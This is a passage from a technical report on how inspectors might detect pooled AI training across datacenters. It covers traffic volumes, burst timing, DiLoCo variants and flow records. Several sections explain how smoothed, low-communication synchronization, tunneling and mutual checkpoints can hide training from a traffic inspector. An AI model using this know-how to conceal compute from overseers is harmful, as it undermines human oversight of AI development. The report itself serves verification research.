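Sarbakysh and Moskvin compare the traffic of a node running inference with that of a node running training. Their inference estimate uses measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that current hardware running DeepSeek-R1 outputs around 10,000 tokens per second per GPU or less. At 2 bytes per token, a node of 72 GPUs needs about 1.4 megabytes per second. Data-parallel training of the same model needs roughly 100 gigabytes per second per node, about five orders of magnitude more.

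Between sites, synchronization traffic grows with the size of the model, while inference traffic grows with the number of chips that serve users. If each GPU generates 10,000 tokens per second at 2 bytes per token, 100,000 GPUs produce 2 GB/s of inference traffic, or 16 Gbps.

Conventional training of the 671-billion-parameter model needs 1.07 Tbps, still 67 times the inference figure of about 16 Gbps. Low-communication training at H = 100 needs 10.7 Gbps, which is less than the inference figure. About 67,000 GPUs serving text would produce as much traffic as that run, and about 17,000 would be enough if the run sent 4-bit values. This closes a gap of five orders of magnitude without any change to the model or the traffic per chip.

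Larger models would restore part of the gap. A 5-trillion-parameter model would need 8 Tbps for conventional synchronization and 80 Gbps at H = 100, and each GPU would probably serve fewer tokens. But the operator controls H, and raising it to 500 would bring the 80 Gbps back down to 16 Gbps.

The 16 Gbps estimate assumes fully used hardware, and the real figure could be much lower or higher. Many GPUs produce fewer than 10,000 tokens per second. But the chatbot studies described earlier found that a chatbot streaming its answer sends each small piece in a packet of about 200 bytes, so the bytes per token can be up to 100 times higher. Images add more traffic. If each group of four GPUs in a 100,000-GPU site sent data at the peak rate that Sarbakysh and Moskvin recorded for image generation, the total would be 140 Gbps.

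Nearly all inference traffic runs between a site and its users, and very little of it has to cross a link to another AI site. In the simplest arrangement, a request goes to the nearest site that runs the model, and that site answers over the public internet without using the link between sites. A request crosses the link only if the operator forwards it, for example because the site that received it is full or doesn't host the model.

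An operator may also forward a request because a distant site has already processed part of it. Many prompts begin with the same text, such as a long set of instructions, and a site that still holds the KV cache for that text doesn't have to process it again. *KVCompass* (Ling, Fang and Qian, 2026) looked for such overlaps in WildChat, a collection of nearly a million conversations with ChatGPT, after assigning each user to the nearest of eight regions. About 17 percent of the reuse of shared beginnings crossed between regions. If an operator forwarded that share of all its requests, a generous assumption, the link would carry about 2.7 of the 16 Gbps, which happens to equal the rate for low-communication training with 4-bit values.

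An inspector who can see only the volume of traffic on a link between datacenters needs to know how the operator routes user traffic, because a site without its own connection to the public internet would send every answer through that link. Its inference traffic alone could then exceed the traffic of a well-compressed training run.

### KV cache sent between datacenters

Text inference moves little data between datacenters because the chips that work together on an answer usually sit in one building. It moves more if an operator processes prompts at one site (prefill) and generates answers at another (decode), because the KV cache then has to cross the link. The two stages suit different chips, which gives operators a reason to separate them.

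Engineers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University propose this arrangement in *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026). Their analysis centers on how fast a group of chips produces cache, which they calculate by dividing the size of a prompt's cache by the time it takes to process the prompt. With groups of eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and prompts of about 32,000 tokens, they measured nearly 60 Gbps per group for MiniMax-M2.5, 33 Gbps for Qwen3-235B, and only 2.6 Gbps for Ring-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters.

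The difference comes from the models' design. In MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-235B, every layer stores data for each token of the prompt, so the whole cache grows with the prompt. In Ring-2.5-1T, a hybrid model, seven of every eight layers keep a fixed-size summary instead, and the remaining layers compress their data. The Moonshot team estimates the total saving at about 36 times.

A prefill cluster has to send out cache as fast as it produces it, or its chips will sit idle. The bandwidth it needs is therefore the rate per group times the number of groups. A cluster of 512 H200 GPUs has 64 groups, so it needs 3.8 Tbps for MiniMax-M2.5, 2.1 Tbps for Qwen3-235B and about 170 Gbps for Ring-2.5-1T. The two higher figures exceed what the 671-billion-parameter model needs to synchronize at every training step, and 512 GPUs would be a small fraction of a large site.

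The team puts the traffic from a prefill datacenter with 10,000 GPUs at 1.8 Tbps, which it considers well within the capacity of physical links between datacenters. This matches the rate for Ring-2.5-1T with prompts of 128,000 tokens, at which each group of GPUs produces 1.46 Gbps. Longer prompts lower the rate because processing time grows faster than the size of the cache. With prompts of 32,000 tokens, the same datacenter would need about 3.2 Tbps. Serving MiniMax-M2.5 instead would take about 75 Tbps, so an operator would be unlikely to build it that way.

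The case study is much smaller. Moonshot connected 32 H200 GPUs for prefill to a cluster of 64 less powerful H20 GPUs over a link of about 100 Gbps, and used an internal hybrid model with a trillion parameters. A scheduler sent prompts with more than 19,400 new tokens, about half of all requests, to the H200 cluster and kept shorter ones on the H20 cluster. The average traffic out of the prefill cluster was about 13 Gbps. The team calculated this figure with a model of the system, using measured processing times and an assumed distribution of request lengths, so it is a prediction for a realistic set-up and not a measurement of traffic.

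Even so, 13 Gbps from 32 GPUs is more than the 10.7 Gbps that two sites, whatever their size, would need to train the 671-billion-parameter model at H = 100. At the same rate per chip, about 2,600 prefill GPUs would produce as much traffic as conventional synchronization. An operator that moves KV cache between sites has a legitimate commercial reason for any traffic rate that pooled training could produce.

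It is uncertain how many operators will send cache between regions. Ling and colleagues design a system for this kind of multi-region service and reject the practice as uneconomical. When a popular prompt is needed in another region, their system sends the text, at a few bytes per token, and chips there recompute the cache. In Moonshot's case, the cache for a 32,000-token prompt takes up about 735 megabytes, more than 5,000 times the size of the text.

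The two teams disagree less than it seems, because both use the same ratio. Ling and colleagues would transfer the KV cache whenever the available bandwidth exceeds the cache per token divided by the processing time per token. Moonshot calculates this ratio as about 3 Gbps for its internal model and 60 Gbps for MiniMax-M2.5. Ling and colleagues assume that regions communicate over the public internet, where a single transfer rarely gets that much bandwidth. A transfer between AI sites with their own fiber easily could, and their rule would then favor sending the cache. Pooled training over the same fiber would also benefit from the spare capacity, so KV cache traffic makes the most commercial sense on the links where an inspector most needs a clear signal.

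### Bulk copying

Cloud companies were copying enormous amounts of data between their sites long before pooled training. Google's Effingo service moves data inside the company and on behalf of its cloud customers, as Nawrot and Morton explained in *Effingo* (2023). Slashdot's *Need To Move 1.2 Exabytes Across the World Every Day?* (2024) reports that it moves an average of 1.2 exabytes a day, a figure from a paper Google presented at the SIGCOMM networking conference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Effingo* (2024) reports that Gary Illyes of Google gave a matching rate of 14 terabytes per second and said the data includes ranking signals, web and media indexes and possibly people's photos.

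Google's copying averages about 111 Tbps across its whole network, roughly the full capacity of the link that DriveNets announced between two WhiteFiber datacenters. Synchronizing the 671-billion-parameter model at every step would add 1 percent to that traffic, and synchronizing every 100 steps (H = 100) would add about 0.01 percent. But an inspector would look at one link at a time, and Google's figures don't show how the copying divides among routes. If it spread evenly over 100 routes, each would carry about 1.1 Tbps, the same as one conventional pooled run.

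Comparable totals for Meta and Microsoft do not seem to be public. Outside the industry, ESnet, which connects the US Department of Energy's laboratories, carried 1.77 exabytes in 2024, an average of about 450 Gbps. The largest recipient among the laboratories, a supercomputing center in California, took in 75.3 petabytes, or about 19 Gbps on average. That rate is a little less than twice what a low-communication training run of the 671-billion-parameter model would send at H = 100.

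AI companies also produce other bulk traffic, and its size often depends on the same N that sets the synchronization rate. Copying the finished 671-billion-parameter model to another site moves 1.342 terabytes, as much as one synchronization with 2-byte values. A checkpoint is about three times larger, because a training job has to save two running averages for each weight along with the weight itself. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues use the same factor of three for the data that a new participant needs to join a run. An operator that backs up one checkpoint per hour to a second site uses about 9 Gbps if it stores every number in 2 bytes. That is within a fifth of the synchronization rate at H = 100, although the backup traffic flows in only one direction.

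### The rates side by side

All synchronization figures in the table are for the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps and two sites. Rates are one-way averages unless otherwise noted.

| Traffic | Conditions | Rate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronization at every step | 2 bytes per value | 1.07 Tbps | Calculated |
| Synchronization every 100 steps | 2 bytes per value | 10.7 Gbps | Calculated |
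| Synchronization every 100 steps | 4 bits per value | 2.7 Gbps | Calculated |
| Pipeline split | Width 16,384, one million tokens per second | 262 Gbps | Calculated |
| Training between two nodes | Four GPUs, 3.7 and 8 billion parameters | 8 to 24 Gbps | Measured |
| Low-communication training between two nodes | 8 billion parameters, H = 500 | Spikes of 1.2 to 1.6 Gbps | Measured |
| Text inference at two nodes | 70 billion parameters, model on one node | 0.00008 Gbps | Measured |
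| Text inference at a whole site | 100,000 GPUs, 10,000 tokens per second each | 16 Gbps, nearly all of it to and from users | Calculated |
| KV cache, full attention in every layer | 512 GPUs | 2.1 to 3.8 Tbps | Calculated from measured speeds |
| KV cache, hybrid model | 512 GPUs | 170 Gbps | Calculated from measured speeds |
| KV cache, hybrid model | 10,000 GPUs, very long prompts | 1.8 Tbps | Calculated from measured speeds |
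| KV cache in Moonshot's case study | 32 GPUs for prefill | 13 Gbps | Calculated from measured speeds |
| Hourly checkpoint to a second site | 671 billion parameters, 2 bytes per value | 9 Gbps | Calculated |
| Google's bulk copying | All sites together, 2024 | 111 Tbps | Reported by Google |
| ESnet | Whole network, 2024 | 450 Gbps | Reported by ESnet |

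## Whether training shows up as regular bursts

Low-communication training, KV cache transfers and backups can all produce the same average rate on a link, so a byte count won't identify pooled training. Timing might work better. A training run repeats the same few operations thousands of times, and if every repetition ends in a transfer, the transfers should be evenly spaced. An inspector could look for that spacing even on a link whose daily total is normal.

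### Compute, exchange, repeat

In ordinary synchronous training, the sites exchange gradients at every step. While the chips compute, the sites have no finished gradients to send. The gradients from both sites are then ready at about the same time, and the chips wait while the gradients cross the link. The link therefore alternates between idle periods and bursts, in a pattern that repeats every training step.

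Researchers have seen regular bursts from training inside datacenters. *On the Burstiness of Distributed Machine Learning Traffic* (2024) reports measurements of ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, training over a single 100 Gbps switch. Long stretches with almost no traffic alternated with series of bursts, and the number of bursts in a series was related to the number of layers in the model. For language models, *Generative AI in Data Center Networking* (2024) describes network connections that jump to full capacity and stay there for several seconds to tens of seconds, whereas ordinary cloud traffic averages less than 20 percent of capacity and changes over hours. According to *Beyond Traffic Matrix* (2026), cloud traffic is predictable in outline but random in detail, while training traffic is predictable in detail too because it follows a fixed schedule.

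Splitting a model into a pipeline produces its own regular traffic cycle. Engineers cut each batch into small portions and feed them through the groups of layers one after another. Traffic climbs as the first portions enter, levels off while every group is busy, and drops as the last ones leave. *HyGra* (2026) uses this cycle to speed up network simulations.

All of this evidence comes from traffic between machines in one datacenter, and most of that traffic never reaches a link between sites. In a data-parallel run, the link would carry one exchange per step, which should make the pattern simpler.

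### Finding a period in a traffic record

Suppose the inspector has a tap that counts the bytes crossing the link in each second. Autocorrelation is the standard way to look for a hidden period. The analyst shifts the record by k seconds and measures how well the shifted copy matches the original:

r(k) = Σ (x_t − m)(x_{t+k} − m) / Σ (x_t − m)²

Here x_t is the traffic in second t, and m is the average. At a shift of k = 0, the traffic is compared with itself, so r is 1. If traffic in different seconds is unrelated, r stays close to 0 at other shifts, but if a burst returns every 1,000 seconds, r rises again at k = 1,000, 2,000 and so on.

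For example, a link might carry 100 Gbps of other traffic that fluctuates randomly by about 30 Gbps, while the sites repeatedly train for 1,000 seconds and then spend 36 seconds exchanging 1.342 terabytes at 300 Gbps. The exchanges would account for about three quarters of the total variation, so r would reach about 0.77 at a shift of 1,036 seconds. The pattern would be obvious on a graph.

Change-point detection works on individual bursts, by looking for moments when the average rate jumps. A simple version keeps a running score:

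S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − c)

The analyst sets c to about half the jump that matters, or 150 Gbps in the example, and m to the usual level of 100 Gbps. Between bursts, the score falls back to zero. During an exchange it rises by about 150 every second, so an alarm set at 600 would trigger after about four seconds. The method also gives the size of each burst. Repeated bursts of 1.342 terabytes above the usual level would suggest a model with 671 billion weights at 2 bytes each, or 2.7 trillion at 4 bits each.

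Change-point detection works well even when bursts are unevenly spaced, but only if each burst stands out. Autocorrelation can find a pattern too faint to see in any single cycle if the spacing is regular and the record is long.

Both methods depend on how often the inspector samples the traffic. Finding a period requires more than two readings per cycle, and seeing the shape of a burst requires several readings while it lasts. Sarbakysh and Moskvin took 15-second readings, in which conventional training appeared as a flat line at around 2 gigabytes per second. They note that the true signal was a series of spikes close to the connection's full speed. Each reading recorded only the average of many spikes.

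Slow sampling can also produce a false period. If two sites exchange gradients every 10 seconds in bursts of 2.7 seconds, successive 15-second readings alternately contain two bursts and one. The recorded rate then alternates between 1.43 and 0.72 Tbps, with an apparent period of 30 seconds, three times the real one.

Readings once per second would avoid this problem for most pooled runs, because training steps for large models last several seconds. A day of readings is only 86,400 numbers for each direction. Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that millisecond precision would be much harder to achieve, but an inspector of links between sites would seldom need it.

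Even 15-second readings are frequent enough to detect low-communication training, as long as the inspector monitors the link for long enough. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's 10-billion-parameter model, synchronized only once every 38 minutes, so a full day of monitoring would have recorded about 38 exchanges.

### DiLoCo

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced the method that gives the family its name. With two sites, one round goes like this:

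1. Both sites start from the same weights w.
2. Each trains alone for H steps on its own data, ending with weights w_A and w_B.
3. Each computes its total change, d_A = w − w_A and d_B = w − w_B.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them, d = (d_A + d_B)/2.
5. Both apply the average to the old weights: v ← a·v + d, then w ← w − s·v.

Only step 4 uses the link. In step 5, v carries over part of the changes from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum that steadies the direction of training. With a = 0 and s = 1, the new weights are the average of w_A and w_B. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025), a replication, uses a = 0.9 and s = 0.8.

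In the main 2023 experiment, eight groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model with H = 500. They started from a partly trained model and ran for another 64,000 steps, so the low-communication phase contained 128 exchanges. The resulting model predicted held-out text slightly better than one trained conventionally on the same amount of data, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 15.02 against 15.30. Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut communication twentyfold and worsened perplexity by only 2.9 percent.

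Plain DiLoCo would be easy to recognise on a link that carries little else. With the 671-billion-parameter model, 10-second steps and H = 100, each site sends 1.342 terabytes after every 1,000 seconds of training. That fills a 400 Gbps link for about 27 seconds, and then the training traffic stops until the next round.

Both sites sit idle during those 27 seconds, about 2.6 percent of the time. For an operator with 100,000 accelerators, that is like leaving 2,600 switched off. On a 100 Gbps link, the sites would be idle almost 10 percent of the time. The operator also pays for a link that it uses for less than half a minute in every quarter of an hour. It therefore has good commercial reasons to change the schedule.

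Sites can avoid most of the waiting by continuing to train while the data is in transit. *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo* (2025) describes a variant in which the averaging runs alongside the next training steps and the sites apply its result late. If the operator spread each transfer over the full 1,000 seconds, the 27-second burst would become a constant 10.7 Gbps stream.

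### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes to DiLoCo. It splits the model into P fragments, each a few layers deep, and gives each fragment its own place in the synchronization schedule. It also lets training continue during each transfer and rounds the values to 4 bits before sending them.

Each fragment p has an offset t_p, and the sites synchronize it whenever the step number t satisfies (t − t_p) mod H = 0. For that fragment alone, each site computes

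d_p = w_p(t − H) − w_p(t)

and the sites average the results and apply step 5 to it, as in plain DiLoCo. With H = 100 and two fragments, the first goes out at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Every fragment still gets 100 local steps between synchronizations, but the link is busy twice as often with half as much data.

The averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, after the site has trained further. The site blends the two versions:

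w_p ← α·(its own version) + (1 − α)·(the shared version)

At α = 1 a site would ignore the other site, and at α = 0 it would discard whatever it learned about that fragment while waiting. Delays of up to 10 steps raised the model's error by less than 0.2 percent. The team recommends a delay of no more than 5 steps, because longer delays save hardly any more time.

In the test of the full Streaming DiLoCo method, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Conventional training exchanged 4,418 terabytes between the two groups of chips, and Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11. The models scored about the same on a common-sense test (54.2 percent with Streaming DiLoCo and 53.9 with conventional training), but the Streaming DiLoCo model did slightly worse on a set of easy science questions. Splitting the 24 layers into groups of three also cut the peak data rate to an eighth.

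Suppose the operator splits the 671-billion-parameter model into 20 equal fragments and keeps H at 100. A 67-gigabyte fragment is then due every 50 seconds and takes 1.3 seconds to send at full speed on a 400 Gbps link, so staggering alone replaces one large burst with 20 small ones. But the sites can tolerate a delay of five steps, which is also 50 seconds. If the operator spreads each fragment over that time, one transfer ends as the next begins, and the link carries a steady 10.7 Gbps throughout the run.

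A footnote in the paper describes a hypothetical extension of the idea, a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters. The stated aims of the whole design are to lower the peak and reduce waiting.

Smoothing works less well on slow connections. In *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), the five-step overlap raised the share of time that chips spent computing from 85 to 95 percent at 10 Gbps. At 200 Mbps the share rose only from 53 to 54 percent, and at 100 Mbps it stayed at 36 percent, because a transfer took far longer than five steps and the chips still had to wait. Runs over ordinary internet connections may therefore keep a visible on-off pattern, while large sites with their own fiber can smooth their traffic almost completely.

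### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still needs all sites to run in step, so a failure at one can delay the rest. Google DeepMind's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, drops that requirement. It divides the accelerators into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and connects them through a central synchronizer that runs on ordinary processors.

A learner trains without pausing. After each step it sends the synchronizer a short status message with its step count and, for every fragment, how many steps and tokens it has processed since that fragment was last updated. When a fragment is due for an update, the synchronizer waits for a minimum number of learners to report, allows a short grace period for slower ones, and fetches the fragment from those that are ready. It averages their versions, applies the outer update and sends the result back. Each learner overwrites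 its own version when the new one arrives.

The synchronizer weights each learner by n·(n/c), where n is the number of tokens it processed since the last update and c is the number of steps it took. If two learners each take 24 steps and one processes twice as many tokens, that learner's version counts four times as much.

The main experiments used 24 fragments and H = 24, so one fragment was due at every step, and a transfer could last two steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports results for eight learners and ordinary models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, as well as two mixture-of-experts models. After a trillion tokens of training, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for a conventionally trained one. In a simulated cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, conventional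 training kept 58 percent of its normal speed, and Decoupled DiLoCo kept 88 percent with similar benchmark scores.

Google's 12-billion-parameter run over 2 to 5 Gbps had one learner in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. Its steps took about as long as when all eight learners were in one datacenter, and each exchange fitted within a single step. The team calls its speed comparison with conventional training somewhat contrived, because an operator would reserve extra bandwidth for a serious conventional run and nobody had done so for this one.

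It isn't settled how well the DiLoCo family preserves model quality. Acker and colleagues trained a 550-million-parameter chatbot on eight GPUs with plain DiLoCo. Training went smoothly but ended with a higher error than conventional training. After fine-tuning, the chatbot scored 24.7 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which random guessing would score 25, while the conventionally trained one scored 33.0. Switching to conventional training for the later stages didn't help. Google's team found no such collapse when it fine-tuned its 5-billion-parameter models. The DiLoCo model did worse than the conventional one on a harder version of MMLU (18.6 percent against 21.4) but much better on school mathematics (35.4 against 23.8).

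Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. Acker and colleagues expect the gap to narrow but not disappear in larger models, and DiLoCo also compares better in Google's tests as training gets longer. But none of the tests used a model close to frontier size. If the quality loss persisted at that size, operators would have to synchronize more often, and their traffic would be easier to detect by volume.

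### The rhythm that remains

Decoupled DiLoCo still sends data at regular intervals. For the 671-billion-parameter model with 4-bit values and 10-second steps, each fragment would be 14 gigabytes. Sent at full speed over a 400 Gbps link, the fragments would appear as 0.3-second bursts every 10 seconds. Spread over the step, they would be a steady 11 Gbps, about the same as plain DiLoCo at H = 100, because the smaller values make up for the more frequent exchanges.

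The status messages are sent at the same interval but are tiny. With 24 fragments, each message contains 49 numbers, which is less than half a kilobyte if each number takes 8 bytes. An inspector might pick them out if the learner has its own TLS connection and the operator adds no further encryption. They would be impossible to pick out in a merged stream, and many unrelated programs also send small, regular messages to report that they are still running.

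Uneven fragments could cause a slower cycle. Streaming DiLoCo groups whole layers together, which would leave some steps without a transfer when a model has fewer layers than H. Google's researchers therefore packed individual blocks of weights into fragments of nearly equal size, which keeps the peak at most a third above the lowest possible. In their 5- and 9-billion-parameter models, the table that turns tokens into numbers still made one fragment much larger than the rest, so traffic would swell once every 24 steps. The swelling should disappear in very large models. With 200,000 possible tokens and a width of 16,384, the table has 3.3 billion weights, while an average fragment of the 671-billion-parameter model has 28 billion.

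An analyst might still recover a faint repeating pattern by cutting the traffic record into pieces one training step long and averaging them. This divides random variation by the square root of the number of pieces but leaves the repeating part unchanged. Suppose the repeating part is 1 Gbps and the other traffic varies by 10 Gbps. After 900 steps, or two and a half hours, the variation has shrunk to 0.33 Gbps, a third of the size of the repeating part.

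The calculation assumes that every step lasts equally long. If step times vary randomly by 10 percent, the timing drifts by half a cycle after about 25 steps, and averaging over more steps blurs the result. In one of Google's tests, the learners used two generations of chips, and the slowest ran 18 percent behind the fastest even before the researchers added further variation. If the operator spreads each fragment evenly over the step, the traffic has no regular bursts to detect.

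Some bursts remain despite all of this, but they are irregular. A learner that rejoins after a long failure has to fetch the equivalent of a checkpoint from another learner. For the 671-billion-parameter model that is about 4 terabytes, and Google's design allows 24 steps for it, so the copy would need roughly 134 Gbps for four minutes. To an inspector, it would look like a checkpoint being restored. In principle, an inspector could also see when a run starts and ends, because it adds about 11 Gbps of traffic for months. That increase would be hard to attribute to anything in particular on a link where other traffic swings by hundreds of Gbps between day and night.

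The engineers who flattened this traffic wanted to keep chips busy, use cheaper links and survive hardware failures. Kryś and colleagues point out that someone could also delay synchronization on purpose to obscure the pattern. The traffic looks the same from outside in both cases, so treating smooth traffic as evidence of concealment would flag operators who were only following good engineering practice. Looking only for bursts would miss those operators' training runs.

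### Regular traffic that isn't training

Regular bursts don't prove distributed training, since much commercial traffic also runs on a schedule. Companies back up databases every night, copy storage snapshots to a second site every hour or every fifteen minutes, and ship logs at fixed intervals. On many links, the strongest autocorrelation peak would be at a lag of 24 hours, because user activity and backups repeat daily.

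Several details could help an inspector separate backups and snapshots from training. Backups usually flow in one direction, while synchronization goes both ways at once. A snapshot contains only what has changed since the last one, so its size varies, whereas a model has the same number of weights every time. Backup software usually starts at set clock times. A run that exchanges weights every 1,027 seconds finishes 84 rounds in a day with a couple of minutes left over, so its exchanges fall at slightly different times each day.

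Checkpoints undermine all of these tests. Every checkpoint of a model is the same size, and training software often saves one after a set number of steps, so the timing drifts as it does for synchronization. Two sites that train separate models and store each other's checkpoints produce large, regular transfers in both directions. If each site trains a 671-billion-parameter model and saves hourly at 2 bytes per value, 4 terabytes cross the link each way every hour. A single run of a 2-trillion-parameter model across both sites, using plain DiLoCo and synchronizing every 360 steps, would send as much in each direction.

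The remaining difference is that sites training one model together exchange their weights at the same time, while separate runs save checkpoints at their own pace and gradually drift out of sync. An inspector with a few days of records could check for that drift. But if separate runs at both sites save their checkpoints on the hour, their transfers also start together.

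## What flow records show about who sends to whom

Two sites that store each other's checkpoints on the hour can produce the same traffic timing as two sites that train one model together. But checkpoints go to storage servers, while weight changes go to machines that are training the same model. Flow records from inside the operator's network show both ends of each transfer, so they might distinguish the two cases.

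### Finding jobs on a training platform

The best evidence that flow records reveal training comes from LLMPrism, a monitoring system that engineers at Huawei Cloud and the Chinese University of Hong Kong presented in 2025. They built it for a platform on which many customers train language models. The platform's owner can't look inside a customer's job, so it needs some other way to find out why a job has slowed down. LLMPrism reconstructs what each job is doing from flow records:

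1. It groups GPUs that exchange data. GPUs in one job have no reason to contact GPUs in another customer's job, so each group should be a job.
2. It splits the flows between GPUs into training steps, using change-point detection to find where one step ends and the next begins.
3. It uses the sizes of the flows within a step to tell gradient exchange from pipeline traffic.

The last stage works because pipeline transfers are uniform in size. Each group of layers sends the next one activations for equal portions of a batch. In a model of width 16,384, a portion of eight texts of 4,096 tokens each always produces 1.07 gigabytes at 2 bytes per value. A gradient exchange covers parts of the model that differ in size, so its flows also differ in size.

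LLMPrism identified 19 jobs among 2,880 GPUs. In five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each, it labelled every type of communication correctly from one minute of data. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, or 30 milliseconds in a 10-second step. The platform has used it since October 2024. So addresses, times and sizes can be enough to recover the structure of a training job without reading any content. But five jobs are a small sample. A system that failed on 30 percent of job designs would still get all five right about one time in six.

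### What the platform left out

LLMPrism ran on a platform whose GPUs were used for training, and it had no inference or storage traffic to reject. A program that labeled every group of machines a training job would also have made no mistakes there. The results therefore show how well LLMPrism describes training, but not how often it would raise false alarms for an inspector who doesn't know what the machines are doing.

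Storage traffic may have been missing because AI datacenters often carry it on a separate network, as Google does. *DualPath* (2026) describes the same separation in a standard Nvidia layout. *The Life of a Token* (2026) calls the two networks "backend" (for data exchanged during training) and "frontend" (for datasets, checkpoints and logs).

If the same records included both storage traffic and traffic between the machines running a job, grouping machines by which ones exchange data could merge unrelated jobs. Two jobs that read from the same storage servers would end up in one group, and if two sites shared backups, that group could include most of the machines at both. To avoid this, an inspector would first have to get a list of storage servers from the operator or identify them on site.

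Inference can also create tight groups of machines. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes a recommendation service for ByteDance's news app Toutiao, in which 124 servers rank items and fetch the numbers they need from 300 other servers. LLMPrism's first stage would put these 424 machines into one group, as it would a training job. The later stages weren't designed to reject groups, but they might separate the two, since the load on a recommendation service varies with user activity and a training run keeps the same schedule at night.

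The platform's customers also had no reason to hide their training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a harder test. Its dataset has 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised as inference or as something other than machine learning, along with 40 real inference workloads and 19 unrelated ones. The detector reads hardware signals from the GPUs, so its results don't estimate how well flow records would do on the same workloads.

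One minute of data was enough for LLMPrism because ordinary training exchanges data in every step, and a minute covers six 10-second steps. A low-communication run at H = 100 exchanges weights every 1,000 seconds, so most one-minute samples would miss the exchange, and an inspector would need almost three hours of records to see ten exchanges.

### Recognising partners without addresses

In later work at Alibaba Cloud and Tsinghua University, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2025) used even less information. In *SkeletonHunter*, they used the throughput of each network card, averaged over one second, to find out which machines in a customer's training job communicate, so that they could test only those connections for faults. They ruled out recording addresses and ports inside customers' containers, partly for privacy.

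One method converts each card's throughput into a set of frequencies and groups cards whose frequencies are similar, because cards that do the same work in different copies of a model have the same burst cycle. The typical group size must divide the total number of cards evenly, and two cards in one server can't belong to the same group. Small time shifts between the bursts then show the order of the pipeline stages. In an example job with 512 GPUs, each GPU communicated with only nine of its 64 possible partners over the network.

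The system's 98.2 percent precision and 99.3 percent recall are for finding network failures, not for recognising training. It also starts from a list of containers that the customer has already declared to be one training job. Liu and colleagues warn that its groups may be wrong when a customer is only debugging or uses a new way of dividing the model.

An inspector could apply the same idea to two sites by collecting throughput counters from servers at both. In a conventional pooled run, the servers at site A and site B go through the same training steps together, so their bursts should line up for as long as the run lasts. Bursts from two separate runs of the same model would have similar frequencies but drift apart. This test would need trustworthy counters from both sites, but no tap on the link. In low-communication training, however, the sites don't wait for each other between exchanges,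 and in Decoupled DiLoCo they hardly wait at all, so their bursts would drift apart too.

### Volume in each direction

A tunnel that makes all traffic appear to run between two gateways hides most of the information LLMPrism uses. *ScaleAcross* (2026) presents an emulated network of this kind for training across datacenters. An inspector who taps such a link can't see which GPU is sending, but can still compare the traffic in the two directions if the operator doesn't pad it.

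When two training sites synchronize directly and compress their data equally, each sends as much as it receives. In the arrangement described in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, nearly all KV cache traffic runs from the prefill site to the decode site. Backups and copies of finished models also go one way, unless each site sends its own to the other.

The direction with less traffic limits how often two sites could be synchronizing over a link. Suppose a link carries 3 Tbps from A to B but only 8 Gbps from B to A. Two sites training the 671-billion-parameter model with 10-second steps and 2-byte values could then synchronize at most about once every 134 steps, or about once every 34 steps with 4-bit values. The inspector can therefore rule out conventional pooled training between these two sites over this link, however much traffic flows from A to B, but can't rule out low-communication training.

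Balanced traffic is weaker evidence for training, because mutual backups are balanced too. A training run can also be unbalanced on every link. In a ring all-reduce among three sites, A sends only to B, B only to C, and C only to A. For the same model at 2 bytes per value, each link carries 1.79 terabytes per exchange in one direction and almost nothing in the other, so the traffic looks like a backup. The inspector can see the balance only by adding up all the traffic into and out of each site, which requires a tap on every link.

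### Payload size as a clue

A transfer that repeats at exactly the same size suggests a fixed set of weights. KV cache transfers are less regular. *SARA* (2026) models them as arriving at random, with sizes proportional to prompt length. If Moonshot's 32 prefill GPUs sent their 13 Gbps as 735-megabyte caches, about 130 would cross the link per minute. Random arrivals alone would make the amount of data sent vary by about 9 percent from one minute to the next.

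This difference shrinks as the number of users grows. A prefill site with 10,000 GPUs and the same traffic per chip would send more than 40,000 caches a minute, and the random variation would fall to about half a percent.

Synchronizations transfer a fixed amount of data only while the operator keeps the same settings, and sending the model in fragments or at lower precision makes its size harder to infer. A repeated transfer of 67 gigabytes could be one of 20 fragments of a 671-billion-parameter model at 2 bytes per value, a whole 34-billion-parameter model at the same precision, or a whole 134-billion-parameter model at 4 bits per value.

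An inspector who knows the sizes of the operator's models could try to match these possibilities, but a copy of a finished model sent to a serving site could also match. *Handling inter-DC/Edge AI-related network traffic* (Fressancourt, Iannone and colleagues, 2025) gives a range for such a copy of 62.5 megabytes (125 million parameters at 4 bits each) to 1,620 gigabytes (405 billion parameters at 4 bytes each). How often the transfer repeats is more informative. An operator usually sends out a finished model only when there is a new version, whereas plain DiLoCo at H = 100 would repeat the exchange more than 80 times a day. However, reinforcement learning across sites can also involve sending out new weights often.

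### Stable partners and stars

*Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the connections that carry training traffic inside OpenAI's clusters as very long-lived. Between sites, an inspector with flow records collected before traffic enters the encrypted tunnel might find a small set of machines at one site exchanging data with a small set at the other for months. Large runs regularly lose hardware, so the machines in each set would change, and the inspector would have to track each set as a whole.

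Such a set could also consist of storage servers, which may keep the same partners for years. Stability is more useful for telling pooled training from KV cache traffic, because a scheduler can choose a different pair of machines for each request. It doesn't help the inspector when the traffic is tunneled, because the same two gateways carry everything.

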